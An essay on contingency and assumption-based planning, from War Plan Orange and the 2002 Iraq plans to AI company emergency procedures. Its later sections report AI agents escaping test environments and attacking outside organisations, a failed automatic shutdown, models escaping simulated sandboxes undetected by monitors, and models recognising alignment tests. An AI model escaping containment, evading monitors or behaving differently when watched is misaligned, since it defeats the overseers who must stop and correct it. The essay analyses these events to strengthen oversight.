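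Two changes after the First World War strengthened the cautionaries' case. Japan took over Germany's former islands in the Marshalls, Carolines and Marianas, which lay across the direct route from Hawaii to the Philippines. In 1922, the United States signed a treaty that barred it from building new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam, which ruled out much of the peacetime work that might have made a quick relief possible.

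Naval officers tested the plan in games and at sea. Between the world wars, students at the Naval War College simulated a war with Japan more than a hundred times, and from 1923 to 1940 the fleet held 21 large exercises called "fleet problems". Fleets that rushed west in the games tended to arrive badly weakened, and by the mid-1930s the Navy planned to advance through the Marshalls and Carolines. The Marines, who would have to capture those islands, practised landings. Exercises are only useful if people act on the results, however. In an exercise in February 1932, American aircraft carriers surprised Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning, nearly ten years before the Japanese attack.

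### Why the Army's 1924 plan was infeasible

Cannon, then an American Army major, studied the Army's part of the plan in the 1924, 1928 and 1938 versions. He asked only whether the Army could have done what each version first required of it, not whether it would have beaten the Japanese.

Under the 1924 plan, the Army had to assemble 50,000 soldiers in Hawaii within 10 days of the start of the war and have them ready to sail for the Philippines within 14. It had 118,750 enlisted men. About 63,000 of them were in the continental United States, but 46,000 of those were busy with training and mobilisation work. That left about 17,000, roughly a third of the number the plan required. The Army had also recently struggled to mobilise 9,000 men in a test of its plan for invading Cuba.

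The planners had heard the objection. They tested ideas at the Army War College, where three student committees in 1923 all preferred to seize other islands first and delay operations in the Philippines by as much as six months. Another committee wrote that a force of 50,000 was "easier to create in a G1 Appendix than in fact" (G1 was the personnel staff section). General Hugh Drum, who ran operations and training, insisted that the planners change the plan to fit the Army.

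Politics helps explain why the 50,000 soldiers stayed in the plan. Leonard Wood, the governor-general of the Philippines, appealed to the secretary of war to defend the islands for the sake of the country's honour, and the secretary agreed. Cannon thinks the planners then used "cheating" and wishful thinking to make the figure seem achievable. They assumed the Army would have at least 30 days to mobilise before the war began, without specifying what warning would start the mobilisation. They also hoped the Army would reorganise to suit the plan.

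Cannon accepts that the planners had good reason to expect the almost 400,000 soldiers that the Army's mobilisation plan provided for on the first day. But the students had made their criticism a year before the heads of the Army and Navy approved the war plan in June 1924. By the modern tests, 30 days' warning was essential to the plan but not realistic, because a country that starts a war can choose to give no warning.

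Cannon considers the 1928 version only marginally better. The planners no longer counted on a month's warning, but they still prescribed a rigid course for relieving the Philippines. The 1938 version was within the Army's abilities and let the commander on the spot use his judgement. Stanley Embick had a large part in the change. In 1933, while serving in the Philippines, he called the plan to send the fleet there early "literally an act of madness", and he went on to lead the Army's war planners in the mid-1930s.

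The 1938 plan was more feasible partly because the planners had stopped promising quick relief to the garrison in the Philippines. The garrison still had to hold out, but with no date for its rescue. Making a plan more realistic for the organisation that writes it can leave some of the people who carry it out in a nearly hopeless position.

### What the planners foresaw

The broad outline came true. Japan captured Guam within days of attacking in December 1941 and finished conquering the Philippines in May 1942. American forces took bases in the Marshalls and Marianas in 1944 and then blockaded and bombed Japan, which surrendered before they could invade. Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that the war games at the Naval War College had prepared the Navy for everything except Japan's suicide aircraft.

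Nimitz was exaggerating. The planners had planned the advance around battleships, but the Japanese sank or damaged all eight at Pearl Harbor on the first day, and aircraft carriers did much of the decisive fighting afterwards. Orange was a plan for a war between the United States and Japan alone, but the real war also involved Germany, which the United States and Britain decided to defeat first. The planners also did not foresee the long campaigns in New Guinea and the Solomon Islands, or the atomic bomb.

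The planners did best on matters that resemble Wack's predetermined elements. The islands and the distances between them were the same in 1944 as in 1906, but weapons and alliances had changed. The planners' success is also easy to overstate, because over the decades they wrote versions with both fast and slow advances, so some version was likely to look right afterwards. By the time of Pearl Harbor, the military had replaced Orange with a family of plans called Rainbow, which allowed for several enemies and allies.

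### How quickly can an AI company stop a model?

AI companies need contingency plans for a model that does something dangerous before release. OpenAI had two such emergencies in 2026. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks to improve its security (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Under rules it announced in August, a suspicious process had to stop unless staff could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

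On 20 September another model found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the August rule allowed, before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn reports that, under its own conditions, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more tests in which people try to break the system before restarting.

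In November, OpenAI described its current arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes them in detail. If monitoring shows that a research model has reached the internet, the system calls security staff and stops the job automatically. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a particular program. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system itself fails.

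Those 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic trigger starts the switch. In September the trigger failed and nobody stepped in for hours, so a faster switch alone would have saved very little time.

Who can order a pause depends on how much has to stop. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity in response to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that technical staff as well as leaders should be able to start an emergency pause. That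 would probably produce more false alarms, but the people who first notice a problem could act without having to persuade anyone.

OpenAI continually tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its published descriptions do not make clear whether staff also rehearse halting a job. They could set off a harmless alarm without notice, perhaps at night, and time how long the job takes to stop. The September incident exposed a broken shutdown that a rehearsal might have found earlier.

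OpenAI has also begun to reconsider when it needs a reason to stop training. During the September pause, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Missing evidence could then halt a run even if there had been no alarm.

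Other companies' published procedures suit slower emergencies. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind sends a response plan to corporate councils for approval when a model reaches an alert threshold, and how Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Councils can deal with a dangerous ability that testers find weeks before a release, but a model already on the internet would keep running while they arranged to meet.

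Armed forces write contingency plans for wars they are also trying to prevent. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That is a weak reason not to prepare for a pause, because prevention can fail. TechSpot notes that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

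Governments would need plans as well. The players in RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise wanted credible ways to check a company's claim to have built AGI. RAND's exercises can show officials what they lack. A contingency planner would then name the official who takes the company's call, choose the specialists who test the system, and arrange their security clearances and access in advance.

### What a nearcast lacks

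Karnofsky's advice to Magma has the same limitation. It covers what a company might need to do, but it needs much more work before anyone could carry it out. The table compares the advice with OpenAI's arrangements for halting a model.

| Part of a contingency plan | OpenAI's halt arrangements | The Magma nearcast |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Safety, security and research teams, with oversight from a board committee | Magma's leaders in general, and an agency that does not exist |
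| Trigger | A model reaches the internet | Good reason to think transformative AI is within a year's reach, with no agreed test |
| Assigned resources | Monitoring, security staff on call and Control Room | None |
| Review date | At least once every 12 months for the wider governance framework | None, though Karnofsky hoped that people would repeat the exercise |

Karnofsky could hardly have filled these gaps himself, because Magma is fictional and he was trying to work out priorities, but a real company that agrees with him has to fill them. Suppose the company follows his advice about deals with other companies and prepares for a competitor that is about to release a dangerous system. It could put one senior executive in charge of the plan. The trigger could be an announcement that the release is less than 60 days away. Within a day of the announcement, the executive would call the competitor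 and offer to test both companies' systems together, using 20 evaluators and computing time that the company had already set aside.

This plan assumes the competitor would take the call. The company can make that more likely now, as the commander did with the airport, by agreeing on a contact and running a small joint test every three months. If the competitor refuses, the company needs a branch, such as going to the government. The plan also assumes the law allows such a deal, which the company's lawyers should check beforehand. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for a call to slow AI development had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

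The review date is hard to choose. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports OpenAI's 12-month limit, but the company had to change its safeguards twice in 2026, after the July and September escapes. The owner of the plan for a competitor's release might therefore review it every three months, and immediately if the competitor changes its leadership, announces a much stronger model or stops answering calls.

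## What goes wrong in plans against a named adversary?

Contingency planners usually name their opponent, as War Plan Orange named Japan. Naming an opponent lets them study a map, armed forces of a known size and a short list of likely moves, but it can also lead them to prepare for one opponent behaving in one way.

### What a name gives the planner, and what it costs

In 1981 the US Army introduced a doctrine called AirLand Battle for fighting the Soviet Union and its allies in Central Europe. In *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015), Colonel Michael Pietrucha explains that the Army could work out what to buy and how to train because it knew the terrain and had exhaustively studied Soviet doctrine, equipment and supply lines. He gives the example of a short-range stealth fighter, which would have had plenty of well-protected airfields in Europe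 in 1990. In a war with China, its only viable base would be Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could destroy, so range and payload would matter much more than stealth.

AirLand Battle, which was designed for a war against the Soviet Union, had its best-known success against Iraq in 1991. Concrete planning had produced a good force, but the United States was also somewhat lucky that the Iraqi army relied on Soviet tanks and fought in open country.

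Lee (2025) writes in *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* that American planners now concentrate on a scenario in which China invades Taiwan and American forces quickly stop the landing. Lee thinks they are right to prepare for this but worries that they will neglect a long war, a war elsewhere or attacks on American ports. They may also assume away the hardest problems, such as moving supplies under fire. If the United States prepares for only one kind of war, China can concentrate on that war too.

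In the 1990s, American planners built their forces around two scenarios, a North Korean invasion of South Korea and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. As CSIS's *Bad Idea* (2017) points out, North Korea has not invaded, and the United States itself invaded Iraq.

### The Iraq slides of 2002

In November 2001, President George W. Bush told his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, to start planning for war with Iraq. Rumsfeld gave the work to General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) reproduces the slides that Franks's planners prepared for briefings in 2002.

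| What the planners expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The State Department would promote a "broad-based, credible provisional government" before the invasion | The administration dropped the idea, and an American-led authority governed Iraq until June 2004 |
| Iraqi units would stay in their garrisons and not fight American forces | Some units fought, many soldiers went home, and the occupation authority dissolved the army |
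| The post-war phase would last "months", though another entry gave its length as "unknown" | American troops were still fighting an insurgency in December 2006 |
| 5,000 American troops would remain in December 2006 | 133,718 remained |

The last figure, from the Congressional Research Service (2007), is nearly 27 times what the planners expected. By July 2007 the number had risen to 156,247.

The figure of 5,000 makes sense only if the earlier expectations hold, because a credible government with an intact army could have kept order itself. But the expectation of such a government was about what the planners' own side would do, and Franks could not make the State Department create one. Salon's *The Pentagon plan for Iraq* says in his defence that later administration decisions undercut several of his assumptions.

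Naming the enemy also narrowed the planning. The enemy in the plan was Saddam Hussein's regime, and American forces defeated its army within weeks. Troops were still in Iraq in 2006 largely because of insurgents and militias. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, whose history of the war Battle and Blanton quote, say that American leaders spent most of their energy on defeating a weakened army and least on securing the country afterwards. They also point out that the invasion force had far too few troops to guard the hundreds of suspected weapons sites, even though the planners assumed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If the weapons had existed, terrorists might have carried them off.

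### Desert Crossing

Central Command had studied the aftermath of such a war three years earlier. Its commander at the time, General Anthony Zinni, had noticed that he had a plan to defeat Saddam's army but none to rebuild Iraq. In June 1999, according to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people from the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the CIA and other organizations met for a three-day war game called Desert Crossing.

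*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) summarises a report which warned that rival groups might compete for power, that Iraq might break up along religious or ethnic lines, and that a transitional government might face "widespread bloodshed". The report also warned that secure borders and public order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or subservient to foreigners. Zinni asked civilian departments to take on parts of a reconstruction plan, but he says they were not interested.

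The existing Iraq war plan, last updated in 1998, called for more than 380,000 troops. Franks's first estimate in December 2001 was 275,000. By April 2002 he was proposing to start with 180,000 and build up to 250,000, and the planners later considered starting with far fewer. The final plan called for more troops than some of the versions in the slides, partly because diplomacy at the United Nations gave the military more time to prepare. Even so, Strother says Rumsfeld approved 240,000 fewer troops than the 400,000 Zinni had wanted.

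Zinni recalls telephoning Central Command before the invasion to suggest that it revisit Desert Crossing, and being told, "What's that? Never heard of it." But Victor Renuart, one of Franks's senior officers, says the planners considered the game's conclusions and rejected them because they required too large a force.

More troops might not have been enough either. Thomas Blanton, who helped publish the slides, told CBS News that the game suggested Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops (*War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*). Desert Crossing therefore casts doubt on the planners' assumptions, but it is weaker evidence that Zinni's plan would have worked.

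### How secrecy protected the assumptions

Franks's planners worked in a secret compartment called Polo Step, open only to people with special permission. One slide describes the work as "limited to a very small group" and the planners as thinking "outside the box" but "inside a compartment". Franks had already briefed the president four times when he told reporters in May 2002 that his boss had not yet asked him for a plan.

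American doctrine requires assumptions to be realistic, but a small group may not know whether its own are. Diplomats, regional specialists and Iraqis were best placed to judge whether Iraq could have a credible government by the day of the invasion, but the planners could consult few of them without revealing the plan. After the analyst William Arkin disclosed Polo Step in June 2002, investigators questioned more than 1,000 people about the leak, which gave anyone with doubts a strong reason not to discuss them with an outsider.

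Secrecy explains only part of the failure. *After Saddam* (Bensahel, Oliker and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the Army, found that senior policymakers throughout the government expected Iraqis to greet American troops as liberators and Iraqi ministries to keep working. These assumptions went largely unchallenged, and nobody prepared for them to be wrong. Showing the plan to more people who shared them would not have helped. Franks needed a few people with access to the plan whose job was to argue against it, which would not have required publishing anything.

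### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Planners can know an opponent's forces well and still misread how its leaders reason. American officers had planned for war with Japan for decades, and from 1940 American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages. Yet Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, thought "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) explains why Japan's leaders attacked anyway.

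In July 1941 Japan occupied southern Indochina, and Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. He meant to let Japan keep buying some oil, but Acheson and other officials refused the necessary permits, and Roosevelt did not overrule them when he found out. Japan lost about 80 per cent of its oil supply and had stocks for two years at most. Getting the oil back would have required withdrawing from Indochina and China, which Japan's leaders thought would end its hopes of being a great power. The alternative was to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which they believed would mean war with the United States.

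Waiting looked even worse to the Japanese. Their navy had 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage in 1941, and they expected this to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. American industrial strength, which was supposed to deter Japan, therefore gave it a reason to act sooner.

Planners can agree with an adversary about the odds of winning a war and still wrongly predict whether it will fight, because they misjudge how it values the outcomes. Suppose both sides agreed that Japan had a 15 per cent chance of keeping its empire by fighting. Score success as 100 and submission as 0. An American who scored defeat at −100 would value war at 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 100, or −70, and conclude that Japan would submit. But Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in. If defeat was only slightly worse than submission, say −10,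 war was worth 15 − 8.5, or 6.5, and Japan would fight.

Japan's leaders also misjudged their adversary. They hoped that heavy losses would persuade the Americans to settle. They did not see how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war over British and Dutch colonies, and their attack on Pearl Harbor removed that obstacle.

Record argues that the embargo provoked the war. His argument is persuasive about the timing, but Japan's leaders had formally accepted the risk of war on 2 July, before the embargo began. Some Americans judged Japan's leaders correctly. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, warned in November that Japan might risk national suicide rather than yield to foreign pressure.

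### Planning for kinds of action

One way to respond to these failures is to prepare for what an opponent might do, whoever it turns out to be. Paul Davis of RAND calls this capabilities-based planning in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Planners list many possible conflicts and identify the difficult tasks that recur in them. They then test different forces on each task under widely varying conditions and choose what to buy within a budget.

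One of Davis's tasks is to stop an invading army from the air within 100 kilometres. In a simplified version of his calculation, which leaves out reinforcements,

distance = speed × (delay + vehicles ÷ (aircraft × kills per aircraft per day))

The delay is the number of days before aircraft can get past the air defences, and "vehicles" is the number of armoured vehicles they must destroy to stop the army. Suppose each aircraft destroys four a day.

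| Conditions | 200 aircraft | 400 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 35 km a day, 1-day delay, 1,000 vehicles | 79 km | 57 km |
| The same, but the army moves at 70 km a day | 158 km | 114 km |
| The same as the first, but a 5-day delay | 219 km | 197 km |
| The same as the first, but 3,000 vehicles | 166 km | 101 km |

A planner who considered only the first case would be satisfied with 200 aircraft. Doubling that number would almost be enough against a larger army but would help little against strong air defences, so some of the money should be spent on defeating those defences instead. The planner can learn this without predicting which country will invade.

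Pietrucha objects that capabilities-based planning, which the Pentagon adopted in 2001, leaves the military preparing for a "nameless, faceless adversary" with no geography, allies, aims or weaknesses. He blames it for the death of American strategy and cites as evidence the opponents it failed to deter, from al-Qaeda to Russia. But he doesn't show that planning against named enemies would have deterred them.

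His point about geography is stronger, and Davis largely accepts it. Davis agrees that serious planning needs concrete scenarios, and his own list includes a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He opposes planning around just one or two enemies and one set of assumptions about them. CSIS calls the dispute largely false because both sides study threats and differ over how many.

Capabilities-based planning is also mainly a way to decide what forces to have. Someone still has to write the plan for a particular war. The Pentagon had already adopted the approach when Franks's planners made their assumptions about Iraq.

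### Who is the adversary in an AI plan?

Planners for transformative AI have at least three possible adversaries: a rival company, a rival state and the AI system itself. Magma, the company in Karnofsky's nearcast, has to worry about all three.

A rival company's intentions are probably the easiest to judge. Planners can read its safety policies, watch what it releases and talk to people who have worked there. Its promises are weak evidence because they are easy to make. Delaying a profitable product to finish safety tests is better evidence of its priorities. A rival may be rushing only because it thinks its competitors are. Magma can test this by proposing that both companies delay, as far as competition law allows.

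Planners can learn more about a rival state's capabilities than about its intentions. Data centres and power stations are hard to hide, and chip purchases leave records. Speeches and budgets give some evidence of its aims, and intercepted messages may give more, but the Americans were intercepting Japanese messages in 1941 and were still surprised. Japan's decision to attack suggests that planners should ask how the choices look to the other government, and especially whether it expects its position to get worse. Limits on chip exports might slow a rival state but also lead it to steal a model now, while it could still catch up. The analogy is limited because Japan's leaders could count their remaining oil, while nobody knows how much time a government has left in a competition over AI.

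When the adversary is an AI system, planners have no national history to study and cannot assume that it fears defeat or cares about honour. But its makers can run the same system thousands of times, change its circumstances and record everything it does, which no spy could ever do with a foreign cabinet. Good behaviour in these tests is still weak evidence if the system can tell that it is being tested, and a new version may behave differently. Better tools for examining what happens inside a model would help.

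Planning for kinds of action therefore suits the AI system best. A company can limit what a model can reach, and prepare to stop it, without first deciding whether it has hostile aims, is pursuing an ordinary task recklessly or has made a mistake. Some of these measures, such as strict limits on access to the model's weights, would also help against a foreign intelligence service.

Other measures reduce the danger from one adversary but increase the danger from another. If Magma shares its safety research, a careless competitor may become safer, but a hostile state may use the research to build a more reliable system. If Magma speeds up to stay ahead of that state, it has less time to test its own model. Before choosing, its leaders have to say which adversary worries them most and what evidence would change their minds.

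## How can a planner find the assumptions on which a plan depends?

Franks's planners expected only 5,000 American troops to be in Iraq at the end of 2006 because they assumed that a credible Iraqi government would be keeping order by then. Assumption-based planning is a method for finding such assumptions before they fail. A planner applies it to an existing plan rather than using it to create one. Researchers at RAND began developing it for the US Army in 1987, and Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe it in *Assumption-Based Planning*.

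In its Army 21 exercise, the Army had extrapolated from current data to the most likely world 30 years ahead, then planned for that world. RAND thought this was reasonable if that world had at least an even chance of coming about. During the Cold War, the Army could expect the Soviet Union to remain its main opponent for another 10 to 20 years. After the Soviet collapse, no single projection was nearly that likely.

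RAND's researchers started from the assumptions in a plan, which planners could know, and tied each precaution to a particular assumption. Planners had often dealt with uncertainty by preparing for one worst-case world that contained every known threat, but if one of the threats disappeared, nobody could tell which parts of the plan to drop.

### The five steps

The planner first lists the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies the plan, and it is important if its failure would force a significant change to the plan. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) calls these assumptions "load-bearing". For example, the Army assumed it would fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal preparing to do so, but its plan would hardly change if it had to fight alone, so that assumption was not load-bearing. The plan did depend on the Army's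 long-range weapons being effective.

The planner then asks which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the period the plan covers. For Army 21, RAND asked 16 experts, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army was now for. The questions showed which changes the experts considered plausible. Several were about whether the United States was still the world's policeman, which suggested that the assumption that the Army would keep playing a primary role in maintaining global stability was vulnerable.

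The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. One possible signpost for the Army's role was the United Nations intervening in a conflict instead of the United States. But a single case would not show that the UN had taken over, and RAND thought even seven in a row would leave some doubt. Signposts for the long-range weapons were easier to choose, because a rival would probably demonstrate a countermeasure some time before its forces could use it.

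A shaping action is something the organisation does to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better. For example, the Army could spend more on research into countermeasures to protect its long-range weapons. Its global role was harder to influence. At a three-day workshop, officers and other participants imagined a world in which the UN used American ships and aircraft but relied on regional armies on land. They decided they preferred this world to their own, so they looked for ways to bring it about.

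A hedging action prepares the organisation for an assumption's failure. The planner finds one by supposing that the assumption has already failed, making a new plan for that world, and asking which parts must begin now. The workshop participants redesigned the Army around a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work inside the country, and regular soldiers who would train the reserve. Officers would rotate among the three. Dewar and colleagues do not list the resulting hedges, but one might have been to start rotating a few officers immediately to test the idea.

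Their account of Shell has more specific hedges. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, but the platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally limited the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their market. If relations improved, they might drop the limit and let in cheap gas. Shell's planners identified Soviet politicians and economists who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser. Shell hedged by trying harder to reduce the platform's cost and by not buying oil companies at high prices. After the oil price fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team, so it may make the planners look better than they were. But reducing the platform's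 cost was a good hedge because it would save money even if gas prices stayed high.

An organisation cannot take every action immediately, so the planner asks how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning the signposts would give, and how long the action would take. If an assumption is safe for 25 years, the organisation can wait 17 years to start a hedge that takes 8 years, but it must start today if the assumption could fail in 20 years and the hedge takes 20. Some hedges also make failure more likely, just as backing away from a wild animal gives a person a head start but may provoke an attack.

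### Finding unstated assumptions

*Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* describes a simple way to find assumptions that planners have left unstated. In 1995 the Army asked RAND to examine Force XXI, its concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed searched the main document for the word "will", which appears more than 470 times, because the Army used it both for what the world would be like and for what the Army would do. They then tried to connect each statement about the world to an action with a "therefore". In one draft of Army doctrine, RAND found 23 assumptions, 8 of them unstated. Among the examples it published, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing.

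Some statements in the document had no matching action. It said that operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, would need many soldiers, but not what the Army would do about it. The document also included actions without giving a reason for them. For example, the Army planned better measures to stop its soldiers from killing one another by mistake, and RAND took this as a sign that the Army expected the public to tolerate fewer casualties. The researchers checked such guesses with the document's main author.

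RAND identified 51 explicit and 21 unstated assumptions and sent them to 36 Army planning units, of which 30 replied. The planners widely rejected a statement that Asia would need the most attention, which had come from one person's comment on a draft. They also doubted that the Army could always force an enemy to fight, or that every enemy would have a clear centre to attack. RAND concluded that operations other than war were the concept's greatest weakness. But finding a vulnerable assumption does not ensure that anyone will act on it. In 2003, American forces entered Iraq much better prepared to defeat an army than to deal with insurgents.

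Dewar adds that a plan can create new assumptions. A manufacturer that rebuilds its factories to match a cheaper competitor may then depend on interest rates staying stable for three years. Old assumptions can also become habits that nobody questions. He recommends showing the list to an outsider and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. The outsider may then point out an assumption so obvious that the planners never wrote it down.

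It is hard to show that these methods lead to better results. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can "prove" the value of a planning method, and that watching a plan over time would not prove it either unless a competing plan ran alongside. They instead asked whether planners found the method useful, and judged it a success on that measure. But Shell's managers also liked their internal consultants, who had no lasting effect on how the managers worked. Dewar's later evidence is somewhat better. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued growth, which surprised the head of planning. The method had found a real gap, but markets turned down before the company had fully considered the alternative, so the finding came too late to help much.

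### Google DeepMind's assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists its five core assumptions, which makes them unusually easy to find. The first is that developers will keep building AI by the current approach, which relies on large amounts of computing and data. The second is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. The third is that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, though 2030 is plausible. The fourth is that automating research with AI could accelerate progress. The fifth, "approximate continuity", is that general ability will not make large jumps unless inputs such as computing and research effort also jump. Ability could still grow very quickly under this assumption if automated research makes the inputs grow very quickly.

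The plan depends on some of the five assumptions more than others. If AI stopped improving at human level, the safety problem would be easier. If powerful AI arrived in 2045, Google DeepMind would have prepared early, but much of its work might still be useful. The assumption that the current approach will continue matters more. According to the paper, the plan's failure would do fairly little harm if progress stalled, because the danger would shrink too, but many of its plans "will no longer be appropriate" if a different approach takes over. The plan also depends on continuity, which allows researchers to test safety measures on weaker models and leave the dangers of much stronger ones until later.

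Another assumption, in the discussion of acceleration, is that in the near future AI will speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up other AI research. A planner can find one more by using RAND's method of looking for actions without stated reasons. The plan uses monitors, often AI systems themselves, to review what a model does and catch anything harmful, which depends on the monitors seeing enough to recognise harm. This is not one of the five core assumptions, though the paper warns that monitors might collude with the models they watch, and that using a monitor to train a model could teach the model to hide bad behaviour.

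The table shows the remaining steps applied to four assumptions. The entries are illustrations, although the paper does recommend limiting what models can access and funding some long-term research outside the current approach.

| Assumption | What would break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current approach continues | A different kind of AI overtakes it | A system of another kind matches the leading models with a tenth of the computing | Share safety tools for the current approach, so that developers have more reason to keep it | Pay a small team to find out which safety methods would work on other designs |
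| Ability makes no large jumps | A slightly larger training run produces a far more capable model | A model greatly exceeds a forecast based on its inputs | Increase computing in small steps and test after each | Isolate every new model until testers finish, even if they expect little improvement |
| AI speeds up safety research as much as other AI research | AI is much better at building models than at making them safe | Remedies for newly found dangers arrive later and later relative to new models | Reserve computing and the best models for safety teams | Agree in advance to delay the next model if the gap passes a set limit |
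| Monitors can see enough to catch harm | Models can do dangerous work without leaving visible signs | Models solve harder problems without written reasoning, or evade monitors more often | Avoid training that rewards models for hiding their reasoning | Limit what models can reach, so that a missed action does less damage |

### What the signposts showed in 2026

The assumption about monitors looks the weakest. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that drew on 25 expert interviews and mapped how oversight could deteriorate. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

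The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In another test, AISI told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

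The 45 per cent leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so Mythos escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Monitoring still works to some extent, and AISI considers it useful. But a planner who had chosen these signposts in 2025 should now be taking the shaping and hedging actions in the table's last row.

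The evidence on continuity is harder to interpret. An increase from 6 minutes to 40 looks like a jump, but it concerns one ability, and the test does not measure how much more computing or research went into the new model. As with the UN's peacekeeping, one case is suggestive but not conclusive. A company could learn more by writing down a forecast before each training run and comparing it with the result.

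The current approach seems to be continuing. The agents that AISI describes still plan in written text and use tools, which Google DeepMind's definition of the approach allows for. But a model can fit that definition and still become harder to monitor, so a planner watching only the first signpost would have had no warning of the problem in the last row.

There is less evidence about safety research. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people already use AI to speed up AI development, but this does not show whether AI speeds up safety work as much. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies. This is roughly what Google DeepMind planned, and it means more now depends on the monitors.

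### Signposts that someone can fake

RAND warned that a signpost must be genuine as well as clear, because an enemy can fake one. For example, army officers who expect an attack along one road will watch points along the others for signs that the enemy has chosen a different route. An enemy who knows which points they are watching can send a few trucks past one of them to mislead the officers. Dewar and colleagues therefore prefer signposts that are hard to fake, though they accept that planners cannot always find them.

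In AI safety, many signposts come from tests of the model itself. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the results will make it look safer than it is, whether or not it is trying to deceive anyone. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

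Awareness of a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, so Anthropic also looked for signs that it had. Investigators used tools that partly reveal a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The paper criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because the answer determines how far anyone should trust the audit.

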